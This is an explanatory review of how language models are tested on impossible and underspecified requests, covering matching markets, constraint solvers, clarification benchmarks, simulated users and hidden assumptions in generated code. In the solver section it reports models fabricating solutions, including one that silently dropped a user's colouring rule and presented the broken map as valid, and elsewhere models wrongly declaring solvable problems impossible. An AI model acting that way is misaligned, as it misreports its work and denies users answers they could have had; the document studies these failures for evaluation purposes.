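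When preferences include ties, there may be no matching that meets a stricter definition called strong stability. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer the clinic, and the clinic ranks them equally. If Ana gets the clinic, Ben would rather be there, and the clinic is indifferent to the swap. Strong stability counts Ben and the clinic as a blocking pair because one of them would gain and the other would lose nothing. Giving Ben the clinic causes the same problem with Ana, so no strongly stable matching exists. Super stability is stricter still and counts a pair as blocking even if both sides are indifferent to the swap.

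Known algorithms quickly determine whether such matchings exist. Hosseini and colleagues collected 30 solvable and 30 impossible markets for each definition, at sizes 10 and 30. They added a third task, about trading houses, which can also have no solution. The default prompt included an escape option, a sentence telling the model it could return an empty answer if no solution existed. They omitted this sentence from a second version of the prompt.

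Models often recognised far fewer impossible problems without the escape option. On strong stability at size 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 70% of the impossible markets with the option and none without it, even though the scoring without it was lenient and counted any reply without a complete matching as correct. In the house-trading task at the same size, GPT-5.2's detection rate fell from 80% to 20% when the option was removed.

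The collapse did not happen in every case. GPT-5.2 rose from 63% to 73% on strong stability at size 10, and most of its remaining failures were timeouts. For super stability at size 10, gpt-oss-120b recognised 87% of the impossible markets both with and without the option.

Results on solvable markets make that last figure much less impressive. With the escape option, models also returned no valid matching for many markets that had a solution:

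| Task and size | Model | Impossible markets declared impossible | Solvable markets left without a valid matching | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong stability, 10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Strong stability, 10 | gpt-oss-120b | 87% | 67% | 20 points |
| Super stability, 10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 60% | 13 points |
| Super stability, 10 | gpt-oss-120b | 87% | 80% | 7 points |
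| Strong stability, 30 | gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 97% | 0 points |
| Super stability, 30 | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 93% | 4 points |

The difference in the last column shows whether a model can tell the two kinds of market apart. A model that declares every market impossible gets 100% in both columns and a difference of zero. On the larger markets, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2 came close to this. Both would have looked excellent on a test with only impossible markets.

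The escape option can also prevent a model from finding solutions it would otherwise have found. On the strong stability task at size 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 70% of the solvable markets with the option and 90% without it. The option does less harm when a model cannot solve the problem anyway. On the same task at size 30, gpt-oss-120b solved none of the markets in either condition, and removing the option mostly turned its false claims of impossibility into wrong matchings.

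Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models declare a problem impossible when it looks difficult, which would also fit gpt-oss-120b's rejections of valid problems in Yang and Wang's mechanics test. Models made the opposite error when they only had to choose from a list of finished matchings. No model chose "none of the above" for a solvable market, but they chose it too rarely for impossible ones and tended to pick a matching that met a weaker definition of stability.

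Every impossible item therefore needs a solvable twin, ideally one that differs in a single detail, so that a model cannot guess the answer from length, topic or apparent difficulty. For the 7-hour workshop, the 6-hour version is a better twin than the 4-hour one because it costs exactly $1,000, and a model that rejects any request with a tight budget will get it wrong. The solvable and impossible markets of Hosseini and colleagues are weaker twins because their rankings differ throughout, although their size and format match. If a pair counts as correct only when the model gets both items right, a model that always answers "impossible" earns no credit.

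Even a well-paired test can overstate how often models will point out users' impossible requests if its prompt gives them the option of saying that a problem can't be solved. In Yang and Wang's test, three newer models rejected every impossible problem, but the prompt required each reply to end with "solved" or "cannot solve", a choice that users' prompts rarely offer. The perfect scores show that these models can detect a flawed mechanics problem, but not how often they would mention a conflict in an ordinary request.

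### What a solver can prove

Writing and running code helps a model find out whether a solution exists. Hosseini and colleagues found that it greatly improved results on small markets, where the models' programs tried every possible matching. If every matching fails, that proves there is no solution, but checking them all soon becomes impractical as markets grow. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair ten interns with ten places, and more than 10⁶⁴ ways to pair fifty with fifty. A search can stop at the first solution it finds, but if there is none, it has to rule out every matching. At size 50, programs for the house-trading task did well on solvable markets but often ran out of time on impossible ones.

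A dedicated solver can rule out many possibilities at once. Sarkar tested whether language models benefit from using one on 77 problems in areas such as timetabling, seating and map colouring. The model translated each problem into a formal program, and the solver either found an answer or showed that the program had none. For comparison, the model also answered the problems without a solver, either directly or after reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought prompting).

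Gemma 4 31B, the main model, responded correctly to 74.0% of the problems when it answered directly, 98.7% with chain-of-thought and 89.6% with the best version of the solver method. It usually translated the problems into correct programs, except in staff scheduling, which requires counting how many people cover each shift. There, all of its programs were wrong at first, and a third were right after repairs.

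Only 14 of the 77 problems were impossible. Gemma fabricated a solution to three of them (21.4%) when it answered directly, and to none with chain-of-thought. This sample is too small to show that chain-of-thought prevents fabrication. If both methods had the same fabrication rate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than one time in five. Zero out of 14 is also compatible with a true fabrication rate of almost 20% with chain-of-thought.

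Sarkar's clearer result came from letting the model revise its program up to three times when the solver found no answer. Such a failure can mean either that the request is impossible or that the model has translated it wrongly. DeepSeek-V3.2 ended up with fabricated solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems when it received only the message that the program had no solution, and to one when it also received a minimal set of conflicting constraints from the program.

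One problem requires colouring a map with three colours, but four of the regions all border one another, so no valid colouring exists. After a bare message that did not name the conflicting rule, DeepSeek weakened the rule that neighbours must have different colours and returned a map with two neighbours the same colour. When the message named that rule as the conflict, DeepSeek kept the rule and correctly reported that the problem was impossible.

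Sarkar credits the conflicting set for this improvement, but the message containing it also included an escape option, which the bare message lacked. This was an instruction to leave the program unchanged if the problem was genuinely impossible. In the map problem, the conflicting set contained only the colouring rule, which added little to what the model already knew, so the escape option may account for most of the improvement. Testing a third message with the escape option but without the conflicting set would separate the two effects.

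DeepSeek's results also show the limits of a solver's guarantee. DeepSeek fabricated no solutions when it answered the 14 problems directly, so using the solver with bare messages made its results much worse. Sarkar writes that the solver method never fabricates a solution, which is true of Gemma's results but not of DeepSeek's. The solver's proof applies only to the program it receives, so if the model deletes one of the user's constraints, the solver will correctly solve a different problem.

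### Proposing what to relax

A minimal conflicting set shows the user which constraints conflict, but not which one to relax. The workshop's organiser could raise the budget by $100, invite five fewer people or end an hour earlier. Some automatic methods recommend the smallest change that makes a request possible. Here "smallest" has no clear meaning, because only the organiser can say whether an hour matters more than five guests.

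Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models*, present a method that offers several suggestions for delivery requests that no set of routes can satisfy, for example because the vehicles are too small or the delivery times too strict. The method searches for routes that are short and break the constraints as little as possible. These aims conflict, so it keeps a range of compromises, discarding any plan if another is better on one aim and at least as good on the other. A program written by a language model then turns each remaining plan into advice, such as increasing vehicle capacity or widening a delivery window.

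For the workshop, this approach could also suggest combinations, such as spending $50 more and finishing half an hour earlier. But to compare plans, it needs a single score for how badly each one breaks the constraints. The language model writes the program that calculates this score, so the model sets how many minutes of lateness are as bad as one overloaded van. The user might well weigh them differently.

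## How an underspecified test is built and scored

A solver can prove that a request is impossible, but not that a deleted sentence mattered to the person who wrote it. One solution is to use only problems where it is possible to prove mathematically what information is missing. Another is to delete a detail from an ordinary task and test whether models fail without it.

### One missing value

*QuestBench*, by Li and colleagues, relies on mathematics. Every incomplete problem in it becomes solvable after a single question. To define this condition, let *C* be the constraints, *A* the known values and *y* the target. A set of variables *S* is sufficient if

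*C* ∧ *A* ∧ Known(*S*) ⇒ Known(*y*),

which means that learning the values in *S* is enough to work out the target. An underspecified problem is "1-sufficient" if its smallest sufficient set has one member.

The cost of a workshop makes a small example:

- total = food + room
- food = 20 × people
- room = 100 × hours
- hours = 4

The target is the total, and the number of people is missing. Working backwards from the total, it depends on the food bill and the room. The room costs $400, but the food bill depends on the number of people. "How many people are coming?" and "What is the food bill?" are both right questions, because the answer to either settles the total. A question about the hours is wrong, since the problem already gives them. If the hourly price of the room were also missing, no single answer would be enough, so the problem would no longer be 1-sufficient.

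Li and colleagues built such problems in three fields. For school mathematics, annotators turned word problems into equations and removed one necessary value. The logic problems consist of rules and facts about an imaginary person called Alice. To make one, the researchers found two sets of facts that differed in only one fact. One set proved that Alice had some property, and the other proved that she didn't. They then withheld the fact that differed, so the model could not determine the answer from the remaining facts.

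The task in the planning problems is to find the shortest way to rearrange a stack of blocks when the starting position is only partly known. In some problems, the shortest plan is the same wherever the unseen block is, so the right choice is "No questions needed". These problems help detect models that ask questions even when they don't need to.

The models picked a question from a list. The table shows how often they picked a right one when they answered without examples or instructions to reason step by step:

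| Model | Logic | Planning | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 91.3% |

Only the best models reached 40–50% on logic and planning. A simple program that searched backwards for up to ten steps scored 99.8% on logic and 93.9% on planning. Li and colleagues finished the experiments in March 2025, so the models' scores are a poor guide to current models.

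The gap between the fields is partly due to format. The lists contained an average of 3.5 questions in school mathematics, 38 in logic and 46 in planning, so a guess was much more likely to succeed in mathematics.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the models failed only because the underlying problems were too hard. They scored each model's choice of question on only the problems it could solve once the missing fact was restored. GPT-4o's accuracy on logic stayed at 27.4% because it passed this check on all 1,150 logic problems, so none were removed. A problem counted as solved if the model got at least one completed version right, and each version had a true-or-false answer, so guessing would often have been enough to pass.

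The planning results are better evidence, because a model is unlikely to produce a valid plan by luck. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed the check on 4,273 of 7,500 planning problems, and it still chose a wrong question for 46% of those.

In a further test, the models could answer "not sure" instead of solving the problem. About 42% of the planning problems were underspecified, but GPT-4o chose "not sure" for 0.7% of all planning problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4.6%. Noticing that something was missing correlated only weakly with identifying what it was (rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.29), so a test of one ability is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

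### Removing details from real tasks

Outside such puzzles, the model gets no list of possible questions, and a missing detail may be in a file or easy to guess. *LHAW*, by Pu and colleagues, tests agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks step by step. Its tasks come from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (using many online tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code). Pu and colleagues made the complete tasks underspecified in three phases.

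A language model splits the task into removable segments and labels each one as a goal (what to produce), a constraint (which rules or limits apply), an input (where the data is) or context (what background the agent needs). It also scores each segment 0, 0.5 or 1 on criticality, which is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses a wrong value, and on guessability, which is how easily the agent could recover the right one. A segment's priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability).

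One of the office tasks asks the agent to calculate April's pay from an attendance file and save it in a new spreadsheet. The agent would fail the task if it gave the new spreadsheet the wrong name, and it can't discover the right one, so the name has a priority of 1. The name of the attendance file is just as critical, but the agent could find it by listing the folder, so its priority is 0.5.

The model then rewrites the task without one or two of the segments, either deleting the detail or replacing it with something vaguer. In another office task, the original instruction is to colour a table's header sky blue, with an exact colour code. The model can rewrite this as an instruction to change the colour, to use "a specific shade of blue", or to use "an appropriate color".

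On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of variants with deleted details, but on 19.2% of variants with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice when a detail is missing, while a vague phrase encourages it to make a confident wrong assumption. The released benchmark uses only deletions, so it may be easier in this respect than vaguely worded requests.

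Agents attempt each variant several times without being able to ask for clarification. If every attempt fails, the gap is outcome-critical. If some attempts succeed and the results differ, it is divergent. If every attempt succeeds, it is benign. When all attempts fail in the same way, a model judge checks whether the variant is a different but complete task, which Pu and colleagues discard.

The running phase is needed because the scores from the marking phase are only predictions. Pu and colleagues generated 233 variants of the office tasks, favouring segments that looked important and hard to guess. Agents still succeeded at least once on 69 of them (54 divergent and 15 benign), and another 18 had become different tasks. The remaining 146 (63%) were outcome-critical. Without the trials, more than a third of the items would have penalised models for not asking about information they didn't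 need.

The trials have their own weakness, since an agent can also fail because the task is hard. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has a 51% chance of failing three attempts in a row. Pu and colleagues tried to limit this by starting from tasks that agents could do, but the office tasks were so hard that the team had to accept tasks that agents usually completed only in part. Even with complete instructions, the models solved only 45–63% of the office tasks used to create the outcome-critical variants.

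### What the agents did

The finished set has 285 variants: 100 from MCP-Atlas, 85 from TheAgentCompany and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro. Pu and colleagues ran each variant with and without a tool for putting questions to a simulated user, a language model that knows the missing details. The results for MCP-Atlas show the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Complete task | Detail missing, cannot ask | Detail missing, can ask | Runs with a question |
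|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss for most models. (The paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's figure as 72% in one place and 77% in another.) Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have perfect scores on complete tasks because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that all three had solved. The two models not used for selection scored 87% and 93%.

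Asking helped much less on the office tasks. The models solved 29–34% of the incomplete versions without asking, and the option to ask added 4–7 percentage points. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79% and asked in only 11% of its runs.

GPT-5.2's improvement on the programming tasks is probably overstated. Without asking, it solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all 69 of the others, whereas Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical ones. GPT-5.2's results match the definitions of the classes so exactly that Pu and colleagues seem to have sorted the variants by GPT-5.2's attempts and then reported the same attempts as its score. If so, GPT-5.2 would probably have solved some of the 31 in three fresh attempts, even without asking.

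Scores can move by several points for reasons other than asking questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on the programming tasks, but its average score for partial progress was 7 points higher when the question tool was available.

Two features of the set-up also limit what the results show about ordinary use. First, the agents' instructions warned them that the task might be missing critical information, which works much like an escape option on an impossible problem. Second, a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which favors guessing. An agent choosing at random between two possible values would pick the right one at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time, but a user normally gets only one attempt.

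### Gaps chosen to defeat guessing

An underspecified test becomes adversarial when the tester chooses the gap so that the most natural guess is wrong. For example, a model planning the workshop for a department of unstated size might silently assume 25 people. If the department does have 25, the plan works and the tester can't tell a lucky guess from good judgement. An adversarial tester gives the department 40 people, so a model that doesn't ask will fail.

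In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to programming tasks and database queries. Each task contains three to five gaps, which can be missing values, ambiguities or contradictions. They kept a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time with all the answers supplied. Reviewers also rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing.

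The 5% limit would not be enough without those reviewers. If a task has four independent gaps and a model guesses each one correctly 40% of the time, it will get all four right only 2.6% of the time. The task would qualify even though each guess is fairly reasonable.

Choosing gaps this way makes a silent assumption visible, but the failure rate doesn't estimate how often such assumptions cause trouble in ordinary use. If 25 is a good enough guess for 80% of real departments, a model that always guesses 25 will fail 20% of ordinary requests and 100% of the adversarial ones. The test shows that the model guesses when it should ask, but how much this harms users depends on which details they leave out and how often the obvious guess is right.

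There is little direct evidence on how the gaps testers create compare with those in real requests. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that omissions are not random, because people often leave out what seems obvious to them. Real gaps might therefore be easier to guess than a tester's. But what is obvious inside a department may be unknown outside it, and the paper also points out that underspecified requests can have several reasonable interpretations.

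### Scoring the decision to ask

Testers need to pair each incomplete request with a complete version, just as they pair impossible requests with possible ones, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by asking a question every time. They also need to check whether a question obtains the missing fact, whether the model then completes the task, and how many questions this takes.

Suppose a test has 100 incomplete requests and their 100 complete twins. All models solve every complete request, and a silent guess works for 10% of the incomplete ones. A clear question obtains the missing fact 90% of the time and a vague one 45% of the time. The model succeeds if it gets the fact and fails if its question misses the point. Four imaginary models would score as follows:

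| Model | Asks when incomplete | Asks when complete | Right decisions | Incomplete requests solved | Questions per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% | 2.5 |
| Never asks | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% | – |
| Selective, clear questions | 80% | 10% | 85% | 74% | 1.4 |
| Selective, vague questions | 80% | 10% | 85% | 38% | 3.2 |

The model that always asks solves more incomplete requests than any other, but it decides when to ask no better than the model that never asks. The two selective models make identical decisions, and only their results after the reply show that one of them asks poor questions.

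Published tests cover different parts of this table. *CLEAT* (2026) reports how often agents asked about vague instructions and how often they made the right decision across vague and complete ones. Its trained agent scored 85.6% on the first measure and 83.95% on the second, but methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in accuracy. *LHAW* measures success after the reply, but it reports asking rates only for tasks with something removed. Its benign variants are the closest it has to a control. *AM-Bench* (2026) uses matched complete versions of its tasks to estimate how much agents would gain from the answers.

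Trinh and colleagues combine two measures in a score called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps those questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. In their example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

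A higher Ask-F1 does not always mean more solved tasks. On the programming tasks in *HiL-Bench*, GPT-5.4 had an Ask-F1 of 35.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 29.9%, but Claude solved 9.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 1.3%. An agent has to resolve every gap in a task to solve it, whereas recall counts each gap separately. Every task contains gaps, so Ask-F1 also cannot show whether an agent would ask needless questions when nothing is missing.

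Pu and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the gain in performance by the number of questions asked. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was either a supervisor waiting to answer or a busy executive. It asked the supervisor 266 questions and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points, while it asked the executive 124 and gained 16.7 points. The gain per question was higher with the executive (0.13 points) than with the supervisor (just under 0.10).

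That average doesn't show how much the additional questions helped. The supervisor's 142 extra questions added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 points each. Whether that gain justifies the extra questions depends on how valuable the user's time is, which the ratio leaves out. The ratio can also make an agent that rarely asks look better than it is. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model, although it asked in only 18% of its runs and solved just 4.8 percentage points more of the tasks.

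A score that only counts questions also fails to distinguish an agent that states its assumption from one that leaves it unstated. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses a model judge to sort responses into three groups: the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. A user can correct a plan that begins "assuming 25 people" much more easily than one that never mentions the number.

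### Simulated users and model judges

Recruiting people to answer thousands of questions is expensive, so most of these tests use a simulated user. Its behaviour can affect the result as much as the agent's. The general version of the *LHAW* simulator is instructed to compare the complete task with the incomplete one and supply exactly the missing information. Even a vague question such as "Could you give me more details?" could therefore get that information. For MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues used stricter instructions, under which the simulated user gives only details from the original task and otherwise replies that it isn't sure or can't remember.

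In *HiL-Bench*, a language model compares each question with a list of the gaps and can return only the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". This makes the results easier to reproduce, but a sensible question about something not on the list counts against the agent. Real colleagues tend to explain why they can't answer, which may help the agent ask a better question.

Simulated users behave differently from people, which affects the scores. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave information too early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator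 scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

A simulated user that gives information too early is a particular problem for tests of how well a model asks questions. If the user volunteers everything in its first reply, one poor question gets as much information as several good ones.

The choice of simulator also affects the score. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the user. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user. That difference is larger than any model's gain from asking questions on the office tasks in the main *LHAW* results.

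*AppWorld-UL* (2026) offers some evidence in favour of simulators. Its researchers read 312 simulated replies and judged only four incorrect. They also describe the variation between simulators as minimal, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, although the agent scored 39.2 when GPT-4.1 played the user and 44.5 when GPT-5 did. In reviewing the replies, they also asked whether a person might have replied similarly, but most cooperative replies would pass that test. The review could not show whether the simulated users were more helpful overall than real ones.

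Automatic scores are not yet a reliable way to check the simulators either. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, forgetting constraints or approving broken work. Three existing sets of quality measures each caught five or six of the ten. None detected when a simulated user favoured one agent over the others, and their combined scores were even higher for users that approved broken work. The researchers' own measures caught all ten, but they designed those measures after seeing what the others had missed, so the comparison favours them.

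Model judges are another source of error, because they apply whatever definition of a good question the researchers give them. In *LHAW*, a judge found fault with GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of the runs where it asked any, compared with 45% for Gemini 3 Flash. The most common fault was putting several questions in one message. Grouping questions can make a reply harder to write, but it interrupts the user only once, and *LHAW* lists interruption as one of the main drawbacks of asking.

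### Incomplete questions in ordinary benchmarks

Some tests also contain underspecified questions unintentionally. The title of Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, is a question from Natural Questions, a widely used set of real search queries. The question doesn't specify the championship, the year or how to measure wealth. The reference answer is Manchester City, so GPT-4o's answer, Leicester City, counted as wrong.

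Huang and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to look for underspecified questions in samples from four standard question-answering datasets. It classified 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA and 53.4% of those in FRAMES as underspecified, with Natural Questions and HotpotQA in between. In all four datasets, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse on these questions than on the rest.

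The percentages are rough, because the classifier was right on only 71% of 855 labelled questions and 77% of 150 that an expert had checked. If it wrongly flagged a quarter of all complete questions, it would report about 25% as incomplete in a set that had no incomplete ones. The lower figure for TriviaQA means the classifier's error rate must vary between sets, so correcting the percentages would require labelling questions from each set by hand.

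Some of the examples also look more like difficult or faulty questions than incomplete ones. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier flagged it because historical accounts disagree about the cause of death, but the person asking could not resolve that disagreement. A TriviaQA question treats "The Wedding March" and "Here Comes the Bride" as the same piece and gives Mendelssohn as the composer. Gemini answered Wagner, who did write "Here Comes the Bride".

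To test whether missing information caused the lower scores, Huang and colleagues had language models rewrite the flagged questions to make them complete. GPT-4o's score on Natural Questions rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and scores improved in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Gemini's score on TriviaQA, which fell by 1.6 points.

However, the rewriting models had access to the stored answers, so they may have added clues as well as missing details. Huang and colleagues found that the rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, but a clue can narrow down the possibilities without using any words from the answer. They describe the gains as an upper bound.

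Even if the true share is well below the reported one, these sets reward models for silently picking one reading of a question, which is the behaviour that tests of asking are designed to detect. A model gets full marks if its reading matches the stored answer, but no credit if it asks which championship the user means.

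## Hidden assumptions

A model that names the richest club without asking which championship the user means has made a choice on the user's behalf, and the user may never find out. Counting such choices takes a precise definition. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, gives one for programs written by language models. An implicit assumption is a proposition that meets three conditions:

- the prompt does not state it
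- the program behaves as if it were true
- an alternative also fits the prompt, but would make the program behave differently on at least one permitted input

One of Wu's examples is a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line solution returns the positions of the two numbers, although the user might have wanted the numbers themselves. It also stops at the first matching pair and returns an empty list if there is none, though the request doesn't specify either behavior.

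Wu's list of assumptions for the same program includes its use of a lookup table, which is faster than comparing every pair. If the input contains only one matching pair, both methods return the same result, so this choice meets the third condition only if running time counts as behaviour. Whether running time counts affects the totals, because 22% of the assumptions in Wu's benchmark concern performance.

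### Four borderline cases

Suppose a model writes a program that calculates body mass index and treats the inputs as kilograms and metres. Even if those units are the conventional default, this is an assumption, because the user named no units, the program depends on them, and pounds and inches would also fit the request. Following the convention only makes the assumption more likely to be right.

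A reply that begins "assuming 25 people" also meets all three conditions, because those conditions concern only the prompt and the output. Stating an assumption is sometimes a good substitute for asking, so an assumption counts as *hidden* only if the reply also doesn't disclose it. Disclosure can be partial, as when a variable called `height_m` reveals the unit to anyone who reads the code but not to someone who only runs it.

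An inference from context is an assumption if the context leaves other answers possible. If a workshop's organiser attaches a list of the department's 25 members, no other headcount fits and the model has assumed nothing by planning for 25. The same plan rests on an assumption, though a sensible one, if the attachment is last year's attendance sheet with 25 names, because 30 people might come this year. The third condition has to apply to everything the model received, including earlier messages and files.

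The hardest case is an arbitrary choice, such as planning for 27 people when the workshop's organiser would be just as happy with 20. This choice meets all of Wu's conditions, but nobody would call it a mistake to leave the number unexplained.

An assumption is hidden if neither the user nor the context settles it, the answer depends on it in a way the user may care about, and the reply does not disclose it. Wu's definition is broader. The 180 programs in the benchmark contain an average of 3.8 implicit assumptions each, but many of these may be choices the user would happily leave to the model.

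### Extracting and changing assumptions

AssumptionMiner gives a language model the request and the finished program and prompts it to list every decision the request did not require, with a realistic alternative for each. It then links each decision to the lines of code that carry it out. If the user changes a decision, the tool rewrites only those lines.

To test the first step, Wu compared the tool's lists with reference lists containing 676 assumptions. GPT-4o wrote the reference lists. Two developers, one of them an author of the study, checked the lists for only 30 of the 180 tasks and agreed that 110 of 111 entries were valid.

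The best combination of open-weight models reached an F1 score of 0.816, but this is no evidence that the tool finds hidden assumptions. A match required only the right category, such as "error policy" or "data format", and four of the six categories each appear in at least 75% of the tasks. Based on Wu's frequencies, a program that ignored the code and listed those four categories every time would score about 0.82.

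Wu also reports a stricter score that requires the description to match the decision itself. The same combination scored 0.662 on this measure, and a simple method that reads only the code comments scored 0.079. This is much better evidence that the models can recover real decisions. However, the matching is approximate, because the similarity threshold matched human judgement on only 24 of 30 sample pairs.

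Rare categories of assumptions can still be important. In one example, a login system scrambles passwords with MD5, an obsolete method that attackers can break. The program works and would pass ordinary tests. Only five of the 676 assumptions concern security, too few to show how well the tool finds such problems. The tool also sometimes reports assumptions that the code doesn't contain. For example, it reported that login tokens expire after an hour, but the code had no expiry rule.

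To test revision, Wu had GPT-4o switch the most serious assumption in each program to its first listed alternative. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete rewrite), the tool's edits averaged 0.244, compared with 0.306 when the model was asked to edit the whole program and 0.549 when it regenerated the program. But only 83.3% of the tool's revised programs compiled, compared with 100% for the other two methods. Most failures came from decisions that depended on each other. For example, replacing MD5 can leave behind a password check written for MD5. Wu did not test whether the programs that compiled carried out the new decision, so some of the small edits may be incomplete.

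### Sampling answers and looking for disagreement

Another way to detect hidden assumptions is to give the model the same request several times. If the request has two reasonable readings, the answers should sometimes follow one and sometimes the other. Several code-writing tools sample multiple programs this way and ask the user a question only when the programs behave differently.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested whether the disagreement actually appears. The tests used standard programming tasks and versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote up to ten programs per task. Richter and Papadakis ran the programs on the same inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. If all of a model's programs for a task fell into one group, the model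 had collapsed onto a single interpretation.

One of the original tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the task's tests expect the largest whole number. Every sample was therefore wrong in the same way, and nothing in the samples revealed a problem.

The defects increased disagreement on average. Two random programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 2.79 times as likely to differ on a random input for the defective tasks as for the original ones. But on MBPP, a set of 378 short Python problems, all ten programs behaved identically for 50–73% of the defective tasks, depending on the model and the type of defect. With 25 programs per task, the range was 24–62%.

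The shared interpretation was also wrong on 23–55% of the defective MBPP tasks, compared with 10–16% of the originals. (One passage gives 10–11% for the originals, but the ratios in the paper only fit the wider range.) The effect was smaller or absent on the other two benchmarks, whose prompts include sample inputs and outputs that can replace some of the missing detail.

"Wrong" here means that a program failed the original task's tests. A model has no access to a deleted requirement, and its interpretation of the task may be as natural as the original author's. The failure rates therefore partly reflect how unusual the deleted requirements were. Agreement among the samples doesn't depend on which interpretation the author preferred.

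Agreement between samples is only weak evidence that a request is clear, because the samples all come from one model with the same habits. It measures how consistently the model chooses a reading, and a model may always choose the same reading of a request that has several good ones. Suppose half of all requests are underspecified, and ten samples agree on 90% of the clear requests and 60% of the underspecified ones. Agreement then lowers the chance that a request is underspecified only from 50% to 40%.

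Drawing more samples helps slightly. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP tasks, going from 10 to 25 samples reduced consistent errors from 11.1% to 8.5%. After ten identical answers, the chance that the next one will differ could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that bound below 1% takes about 300 samples per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the samples would cover only the readings the model might produce, and these might not include the one the user intended.

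In simulated conversations, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its samples disagreed. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, this raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% on the original tasks. In 23.0% of cases the samples agreed on a wrong program from the start, so the model never asked. Other conversations went wrong because the questions could only concern differences between the samples. If two programs rest on the same basic misunderstanding but differ in a minor detail, the model asks about the detail.

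Richter and Papadakis warn that consistent errors rose to 37.3% of tasks after one question and 48.7% by the end. This rise follows from the procedure and doesn't show that the questions did harm. A conversation stops only when the samples agree, so every task that still fails must end as a consistent error. Total failures fell from 63.6% of tasks to that same 48.7%.

### Constructing the disagreement

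Comparing different models may reveal more hidden assumptions than resampling one model. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) cites a study called Orchid, in which two programs written for an ambiguous request differed on 28% of inputs when they came from the same model and on 57% when they came from different models. Some of the extra disagreement may come from one model making more mistakes than another, rather than from ambiguity in the request.

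In Mitsui's own method, a model lists the points that the request leaves open instead of waiting for samples to differ. For each point, it writes two short programs that should differ only on that point and looks for an input that gives different results. For example, a request to calculate the volume of a sphere may not say what to do with a negative radius. For a radius of −1, one program might report an error and the other might return −4.19. The user sees both results and picks one, and the choice becomes a test for the final program.

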